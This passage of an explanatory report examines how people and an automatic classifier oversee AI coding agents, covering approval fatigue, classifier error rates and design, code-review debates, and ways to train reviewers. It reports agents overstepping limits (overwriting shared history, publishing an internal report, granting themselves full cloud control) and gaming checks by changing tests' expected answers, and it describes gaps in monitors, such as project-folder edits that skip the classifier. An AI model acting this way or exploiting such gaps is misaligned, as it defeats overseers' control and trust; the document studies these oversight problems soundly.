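These figures don't show how well a reviewer would do if the classifier handled the routine commands and she saw only a few prompts a day. She might read those few properly.

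### Fatigue and switched-off prompts

About 17% of testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same regardless of session length. This pattern is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who had answered 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole problem, because even the fresh testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

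Outside the study, many users have stopped most of the prompts from appearing. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Of these rules, 5% allow any command, and 43% allow anything written in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all prompts turned off. For users who have stopped most of the prompts, the automatic check replaces very little human review.

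*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) traces part of the problem to the approval prompts. Users' review of the agent's actions contributed to what went wrong in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 reports, the user had let actions go ahead automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves whatever the script contains.

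Claude Code users reject 3% of the prompts they see, down from 7% in March, but 39% of plans. They may reject plans more often because a plan gives them more to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that plans and previews of edited files give users the most information, while most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line.

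But plans are probably wrong more often than commands are dangerous, and a developer can reject a safe plan because she prefers a different library. So the 39% doesn't show that people would notice a dangerous step halfway down a plan.

Employers and toolmakers should also be careful about what they infer from repeated approvals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that these may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. A tool that uses a developer's clicks to learn what she wants to allow might therefore learn from approvals she gave only because she was busy.

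### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes an earlier version of the check. The agent can read files and make edits inside the project folder without going through the classifier. Most other actions go to the classifier, which receives the user's requests and the action the agent is trying to take, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed these so that they couldn't lead the classifier to a bad decision.

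The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter blocks anything that looks suspicious, and a slower stage reconsiders what the filter blocked. The filter alone missed 6.6% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic thus accepted more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, as a reviewer does when she raises her threshold for objecting.

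The automatic check appears to be better than people at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, not just stricter. It catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones, which gives it a d′ (a measure of how well a reviewer tells the two apart) of about 3.6. If the paid testers refused harmless commands as often as Claude Code users refuse prompts, about 3% of the time, their d′ was roughly 0.8. The comparison is crude because the figures come from different sets of actions, but it suggests that the check objects less often than people do and is right far more often when it objects.

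The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. All 52 were real cases in which an agent working for Anthropic's staff had gone too far. In most of the misses the company examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent might overwrite the project's shared history, which the user knows whether she meant to allow. Employees had refused some of the 52 actions themselves, so people working on their own projects do sometimes stop what the classifier would allow.

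Anthropic said in March that switching to the automatic check is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. Its August study suggests that few people do this.

Tests by outsiders had worse results than the 89%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found that an early version of the automatic check missed 81% of the actions that went too far on deliberately ambiguous tasks, a much harder workload than ordinary use. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, ran the check with other companies' models and recorded harm in 14.8% of test tasks, compared with 19.7% when nothing reviewed the agent's commands.

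Anthropic has also paid for outside testing by Apollo Research, which spent two weeks simulating attacks. Anthropic reports that the classifier's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7% after some changes. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't keep them safe. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study would still have gone through, and he wants more independent evidence that the check can resist malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads.

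### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two methods in real sessions from May and June 2026, from customers who had agreed to share their data. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and a model had graded them for harm. Serious harm meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. The gap appeared at every level of severity.

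These users had chosen how to supervise their agents, because the check wasn't yet the default. A developer responsible for a live database may have kept manual approval because her work was risky. Her sessions would then contain more serious harm even if she reviewed commands as well as the classifier did. People may instead have turned on the check for their longest and hardest tasks, in which case the figures would understate how much harm it prevents.

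Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one method seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose manual approval and the automatic check each had 10,000 sessions, of which 10 involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 of the manual sessions and 420 of the automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harm rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%. Anthropic could find out which method is safer by randomly assigning new users to one or the other and comparing harm across all their sessions.

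### Experts who check an AI's judgment

Testers with nothing at stake may behave differently from experts working in their own field. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos on qualities such as accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw an AI's scores and reasons. The researchers had told them to verify the AI's work but had not told them that 26 of its scores were planted errors, each at least two points off on a five-point scale.

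The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, which gives a d′ of about 1.1. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of the biggest errors, which were four points off, even though they had just watched the video and had instructions to be suspicious.

The experts' mistakes did less damage than these rates suggest, because they had scored every video themselves before seeing the AI's opinion. When the AI's score was a planted error, they changed their own score only 21% of the time. An agent's supervisor seldom has her own answer to fall back on, since she uses the agent to avoid working one out. The AI also caught things the experts didn't. For example, all 12 missed that a biology video put DNA copying at the wrong stage of cell division.

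In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission studied a kind of oversight closer to what the AI Act requires. They had 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany choose between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, while others had recommendations from an AI that ignored gender and nationality or from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of AI they had, and warned those with the biased one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

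The warning made no apparent difference. Participants were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone somewhat favoured women, those who used the fair AI showed no preference, and those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men.

Even when the AI rated one applicant much higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, so they weren't simply obeying it. Gaudeul and colleagues think people were too reluctant to take advice. Participants overrode both AIs partly to suit their own preferences. They also had a financial reason to follow the discriminatory AI, because their pay depended on how well the chosen applicants performed. Most would have earned more by always following either AI.

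The participants were experienced, knew what might be wrong with the AI, and could overrule it every time. In later interviews, they said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI. The experiment doesn't give a catch rate, because either choice between two applicants can be reasonable. But EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from it that human oversight alone isn't enough to prevent discrimination.

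### Should people stop reviewing code?

If people catch so few dangerous commands, they may not be much better at catching mistakes in finished code. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that teams should stop requiring a person to approve every change. Review is supposed to find defects, enforce consistent style, spread knowledge and keep the team aware of changes, and he thinks agents can now do all four more cheaply. He also thinks people overrate human review, citing work at Microsoft which found that reviewers rarely catch deep logic errors and that the main benefits are shared knowledge and code that is easier to maintain.

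Monperrus regards the usual compromise, in which an agent writes the code and a person reviews it, as a dead end. The code looks plausible and the tests pass, so the reviewer approves it without scrutinising it carefully. Reviewers also can't keep up with the volume of code. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on reviews, so someone who now spends five hours a week would need ten if agents doubled the team's output. Anthropic reports that business customers who use the automatic check already submit about 25% more pull requests, though they may have been more productive to begin with.

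Under his proposal, a second agent would review the first one's work. A person would step in when the reviewing agent was unsure, when a change was especially risky or unusual, or when the law required somebody to take responsibility.

Monperrus answers some objections better than others. Two agents may have the same blind spots, so he suggests using different models and specialised security reviewers. Judging whether a change fits the program's long-term design may take a person, but he thinks that question belongs in separate design reviews. He acknowledges that nobody has a complete defence against code containing hidden instructions to the agent reviewing it. The paper reports no new experiment, and much of its evidence concerns how well agents fix problems rather than how well they notice mistakes in somebody else's fix.

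The hardest part of his proposal is deciding which changes a person should see. He would keep human review for changes that depend on requirements no agent has been given, but an agent can't flag a requirement it doesn't know about. If nobody has told the online shop's agents about the Scottish islands, neither will be unsure about the new delivery charges, but a colleague who has handled a complaint from Orkney might notice the omission at once.

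Dropping human review would also remove a safeguard that the automatic check relies on. In the March design, edits inside the project folder skip the classifier because, Anthropic reasons, people can review them afterwards. An agent that makes three failing tests pass by changing their expected answers edits only project files, so the classifier never checks the change. If the team has stopped reviewing code, a second agent is the only safeguard left.

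Many developers put more care into reviewing code than commands. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so awareness of the danger isn't enough to make developers careful. Focusing on code could make sense if an automatic check covers commands and developers do read the code. A study like Anthropic's, but with defects planted in pull requests, could show how many defects a human reviewer catches that an agent reviewer misses.

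### What the new default leaves to people

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* warns that the automatic check "does not guarantee safety", and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In ordinary sessions, supervisors do most of their work before the agent starts.

She can set a deny rule to block an action in every mode, or an ask rule to bring back the prompt for actions she wants to decide on herself. The developer at the online shop could have the agent ask before it touches the table of past orders, so that she sees one important prompt instead of fifty trivial ones. While the automatic check is on, it suspends the broad rules that many users wrote to avoid prompts, such as permission to run any Python code. She can also tell the classifier which outside servers and code stores belong to her company, because it treats unfamiliar ones as a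 risk. These settings depend on her foreseeing what could go wrong, and a new user may not know what to forbid.

The automatic check also makes plans more important. One of the replies Anthropic offers to a proposed plan both approves it and turns on the check, so the plan may be the last thing she reads until the work is finished. The mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking what she meant, so she has to notice any misunderstanding in the plan.

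When Claude Code's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Inside Anthropic, the classifier stopped an agent from publishing an internal report on a public website after an upload failed, and from giving itself full control of a cloud account when the task needed only permission to read bills. At the payroll company Gusto, about one session in ten includes a block.

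A user who reviews only the actions a classifier blocks has more reason to pay attention to each one. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. If she had to approve every action, one prompt in a thousand would involve a dangerous one. At the error rates from March, the classifier would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones, so one block in six would be justified. But she still has work to finish with the agent, and Anthropic doesn't report how often users overrule a justified block. The other two dangerous actions would go ahead without a prompt, and she would have to discover them from the log or the damage they caused.

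## Can organisations choose and train better supervisors?

Even when software automatically checks an agent's actions, people have to judge plans, choose settings and review finished code. An employer can decide who does this work and how to train and test them. Researchers have tried few such measures on people who supervise agents, so some of the best evidence comes from X-ray screening of airport baggage, where people also look for rare dangers.

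### Choosing reviewers by their results

An employer could choose supervisors by giving each candidate a set of changes, planting errors in some of them, and counting how many errors she catches. Enthusiasm for agents is not a reliable guide. In the emissions experiment, people with a low opinion of AI caught more of its errors, though they also rejected more of its correct answers. Seniority is not reliable either, because a programmer with 20 years' experience may never have read the pricing code.

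The set also needs correct changes, because strict reviewers reject some good work, which delays it. An employer might accept that delay for changes to the payment system but assign prototypes to a more lenient reviewer.

Small tests can also mislead. Suppose the online shop plants 20 errors and a reviewer catches 6. Her estimated catch rate is 30%, but she may have been lucky or unlucky with those 20. If *p* is the share she caught and *n* the number of planted errors, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true catch rates that fit the result:

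**(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)**

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96.

| Errors caught | Errors planted | Estimated catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 30% | 15% to 52% |
| 60 | 200 | 30% | 24% to 37% |
| 18 | 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 90 | 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

The number of trials a safety case needs depends on what it claims. The shop's safety case needed a reviewer who stops at least 80% of the overcharges that the tests miss. Catching 6 of 20 planted errors is enough to rule a candidate out. If she catches 18 of 20, her true rate could still be 70%, so that result doesn't show that she qualifies. Catching 90 of 100 would be enough, but at one planted error per working day, the trials would take about five months.

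The top scorer's result also tends to overstate their true catch rate. If ten reviewers all had a true catch rate of 30%, the best of them would typically catch about nine of the 20 errors by luck, an apparent rate of 45%. The employer should retest whoever it picks, using new errors.

### Pairing reviewers who miss different errors

An enthusiast and a sceptic might each catch errors the other misses, but nobody appears to have tested such pairs on agents' work. Two reviewers who each catch three of ten errors could catch six together if they never caught the same one. The second reviewer adds nothing if both miss the same errors, and the same limit applies when two people verify a biometric match under the AI Act.

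Mixing attitudes to AI therefore helps only if it changes which errors people notice. An enthusiast and a sceptic will both overlook a missing charge for the Scottish islands if neither knows how the courier charges for deliveries there. The developer might do better with a partner from the shipping department, whatever that person thinks of AI. The employer could test this by giving both reviewers the same planted errors and comparing which ones each catches.

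A second reviewer roughly doubles the reviewing time and adds false alarms. If each reviewer rejected 7% of good changes, independently of the other, the pair would delay about 14%. Each might also read less carefully, expecting the other to catch any problems.

### Separating the reviewer from the person who wants the work finished

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that nobody should oversee an agent if they benefit from having its output approved. GitHub applies a version of this rule by not counting an approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change. A colleague who doesn't need the change finished by a deadline has less reason to approve it without checking it carefully.

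The colleague also knows less about the task, so in terms of the four conditions for effective oversight, separation may improve her intentions but reduce her access to the information she needs. The developer can partly make up for this by passing on the original request and the agent's log with the finished code, though reading them takes time. The colleague may not be very independent either, if she shares the team's deadline or her manager rewards her for the team's output.

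For this reason, Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to reward good oversight and drop targets that discourage scrutiny. Employers may find this hard even when they accept the argument. A memo to Amazon's software engineers, published in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026), describes measures such as AI use and the number of code changes as "deeply flawed" and long-term outcomes as preferable. But the memo also acknowledges that outcomes are slow and difficult to measure, and predicts that the flawed measures will keep tracking them well for some time.

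### Planting errors in everyday work

For years, airports have tested screeners during real work with a technique called threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out whether she caught it, and the airport records her score. At many airports that follow EU rules, a screener who scores below a minimum must take extra training and pass a test before she can resume work.

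The technique is meant to counter the rarity of real threats. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people miss more targets but raise fewer false alarms when 2% of images contain a target than when 50% do, so rarity makes them less willing to report one. Planting errors in an agent's work would probably make reviewers more willing to object, so they would catch more errors but also raise more false alarms.

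*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of planted threats. Anthropic's paid testers stopped a far smaller share of dangerous commands. Planting threats can't explain all of that difference, because screeners are certified and searching is their main task, while the testers were trying to get coding done. Still, people don't inevitably miss most of the rare dangers they are supposed to stop.

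Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In the same research, 51 screeners rated 600 of the altered images and found about a third unrealistic. In some, the machine had put the weapon in an impossible position. In others, the scene made no sense, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with the threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with the threat inside a bag. Riz à Porta and her co-authors conclude that the scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would catch. But screeners who do better on planted threats also do better in a separate certification test, so the scores are still useful for comparing people. An employer could therefore use planted errors to choose between two reviewers, but still lack a detection rate reliable enough for a safety case.

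A software company could make its planted errors more realistic by reusing mistakes its agents have made. It could also retire planted errors that nearly everyone catches, as the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may do with its threat images. These changes can't remove the bias completely, because the company can reuse only mistakes that somebody eventually found.

Test results can also depend on who runs the tests. *Aviation Security*, a 2016 audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes another TSA programme, in which people carried forbidden items through checkpoints to see whether screeners would find them. When an outside contractor ran these tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse than when local TSA staff had run them. TSA officials suspected that screeners had recognised some of the local testers or otherwise known about the tests. But the contractor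 was more lenient in scoring a separate annual skills test, and pass rates fell when TSA staff took over and marked more strictly.

For agents, the testing software would have to withdraw each planted error before it could reach customers, even if the reviewer approved it. Each planted error would also take up reviewing time. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating a missed planted error as a sign that the reviewer needs a break, a different task or more training. They warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers might then concentrate on recognising the planted errors.

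A tool could also use the scores to decide how often to consult someone. The agent in *Hedwig* learns from a developer's past decisions. In tests with simulated developers, it treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the developer wanted fewer interruptions. Claude Code users approve more than that on average, so this rule would reduce oversight for many people who approve by reflex. A record of how often users caught planted errors would show which of them were paying attention.

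### Rotation, breaks and practice without AI

Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide a long or risky job among several people, and rotation between tasks. Shorter shifts might help, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session, but the study didn't test whether rest restores attention. A new supervisor also has to learn what the agent has already done, so it may be safer to change supervisors between tasks than during one.

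People can also alternate between doing the same job with and without AI, which is meant to protect the skill they need to judge the agent's work. In *Hedwig*'s survey of 21 experienced agent users, 12 worried about losing their understanding of their own code. The more the agent helps, the more output is lost by practising without it. If it makes a developer 20% more productive, working without it one day in ten reduces her output by less than 2%. If it triples her output, she loses about 7%, so practice will become harder to justify as agents improve.

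Employers could make better use of that day by having developers review unfamiliar changes as well as write code, since reviewing is closer to what a supervisor does. Employers should also expect resistance from enthusiasts like those who turned down METR's experiment.

### Training that includes the right answers

Mitchell and colleagues propose two kinds of training. One would teach people which errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output. The other would teach them to notice when their own attention is slipping.

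Warning people about a danger may not be enough. The warning in the European Commission's experiment on discrimination had no apparent effect, but people who saw the correct answers after talking to an AI learned to resist it if it was usually wrong. Training in which reviewers make a decision and then find out whether they were right seems more promising than a list of warnings.

Airport security also shows that training can become a formality. Officials at nine of the ten airports GAO contacted said screeners learned about some changes to procedure by reading a document and signing it. Screeners reported that this didn't ensure they knew how to apply the change. At eight airports, staff said it was sometimes hard to complete the required training while keeping checkpoints staffed. The TSA asked trainees what they thought of some courses and tested what they had learned in others, but it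 didn't measure whether training improved security.

An employer that plants errors could test whether training helps by training half its reviewers now and half later. Before training the second group, it could compare the two groups' catch rates and false alarms on the same changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 30% to 45%, it would need results from at least 160 planted errors in each group.

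### Senior sign-off and Amazon's disputed rule

Another option is to have experienced engineers approve AI-assisted changes by less experienced ones. Amazon reportedly introduced such a rule in March 2026 after outages on its shopping site. According to *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the rule appeared in a briefing note by Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, and applied to junior and mid-level engineers. Rogelberg (2026), in *Proceed with caution*, reports Amazon's reply that these engineers don't need senior sign-off. Amazon also said in a statement that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false.

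NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a broader 90-day policy for about 335 critical systems. Two people had to review each change, and engineers had to use a tool that documents and approves changes. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amazon's denial, since the policy as described covered changes whether or not AI had helped with them. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a CNBC report that Treadwell called the policy "controlled friction" and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI weren't fully established.

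Amazon hasn't published figures showing whether the policy reduced outages. The incidents suggest two ways sign-off can fail. First, engineers might not send AI-assisted changes for approval. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which gave an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code. An engineer who asks an AI for advice and then makes the change by hand might not think of it as AI-assisted. A rule that applies only to AI-assisted work also gives people a reason to hide the AI's help. Second, people can skip review altogether, so the extra reviewer never sees the change. The larger of the two outages NDTV describes, with 6.3 million lost orders, followed a change that somebody released without going through the formal approval process.

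Skilled reviewers are also scarce. Suppose ten junior developers each submit 20 AI-assisted changes a week, and a proper check takes 20 minutes. Checking them all would take about 67 hours, so a senior engineer who spent a 40-hour week on nothing else would have only 12 minutes for each. If only one change in ten affected payments or customer data and needed her approval, she could check those properly in under seven hours. Employers make the shortage worse if they cut experienced staff while agents increase the amount of code. Amazon laid off about 30,000 corporate employees between October 2025 and January 2026, though Roytburg doesn't say how many of them reviewed code.

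### Giving supervisors time and authority

Passi and Singh's recommendations to employers are mostly about what supervisors need from the organisation. They want employers to decide in advance who can halt an agent, withdraw its access, demand a rerun or challenge a result, and to treat this as part of the job rather than a favour on top of a full workload. Before adopting an agent, an employer should secure access to the relevant logs and the right to an independent review after an incident. Incidents should include results that the agent reached by an unacceptable method, such as the average speed based on a single fly. Teams also need a way to escalate concerns, and the organisation needs audits.

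Passi and Singh based their proposals on fieldwork in a laboratory, and Mitchell and colleagues drew theirs from earlier research about automation. Neither group tested its proposals. The table shows the closest evidence for each.

| Proposal | Proposed by | Tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Record one's own answer before seeing the AI's | Mitchell and colleagues | Partly: teachers who did this adopted few of an AI's planted errors, but the study had no comparison group |
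| Plant known errors | Mitchell and colleagues | In routine use at airports; used in experiments with agents, but not as a way to improve supervision |
| Track review times, rejections and requests for evidence | Mitchell and colleagues | Not with agents; tracking requests for evidence is a new idea |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Mitchell and colleagues | Not with agents |
| Regular work without AI | Mitchell and colleagues | Not as a way to catch more errors |
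| Training in judging AI output | Mitchell and colleagues | Partly: feedback helped in one experiment and a warning didn't in another |
| Separate reviewers and suitable incentives | Mitchell and colleagues | Not with agents |
| Time and authority to intervene | Passi and Singh | No |
| Audit rights, incident reports and several levels of review | Passi and Singh | No |

Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, separate reviewers, planted errors and audits don't depend on a supervisor's judgement at the moment of approval. These measures should therefore still work when she is too tired to notice she has stopped reading. That is a good reason to test them first, but an employer still has to enforce them when a deadline is close.

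### Control without reading every line

An employer can also depend less on how many errors the supervisor catches. In Ferris and Bonilla's case study, the woman who built a healthcare practice's software focused her control on the points where an agent's work would have lasting effects. Access permissions and the system's design kept the agents away from live data, and no change went live without her explicit approval. She also decided which lessons from one session the agents would carry into later ones. For difficult decisions, she had models from several companies answer the same question without seeing each other's replies.

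Restricting access protects data even if nobody notices a mistake, because an agent can't delete records it can't reach. Her automated checks were less dependable. The pass rate in one report included only the checks that had returned a result, so if 10 of 100 checks had stopped running and the other 90 had passed, it would have been 100%.

Ferris and Bonilla identify four things to ask about any automated check:

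- Does it measure the outcome somebody wants, such as a usable backup, or only a step towards it?
- Is there evidence that it ran?
- Would anyone see that a result was missing?
- What can it do without approval if it is wrong?

Someone without programming skills can ask these questions but may need an expert to answer them. Her reviewing agents also used models from the same family as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have missed the same errors it did.

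Programmers have stopped reading all of a machine's output before. Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. When compilers began to generate them from languages such as FORTRAN, checking every instruction became impractical, and people developed test suites and mathematical proofs for the compilers instead. Agents are harder to check this way than compilers, which translate precise code, because an agent has to guess what a vague request means and may alter the tests that are supposed to check it.

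The online shop could deny the agent access to its table of past orders and require a person to approve any change of more than 10% to a delivery charge. The approval rule would catch a misplaced decimal point, but not the agent's failure to update the charge for the Scottish islands after the courier doubled its price.
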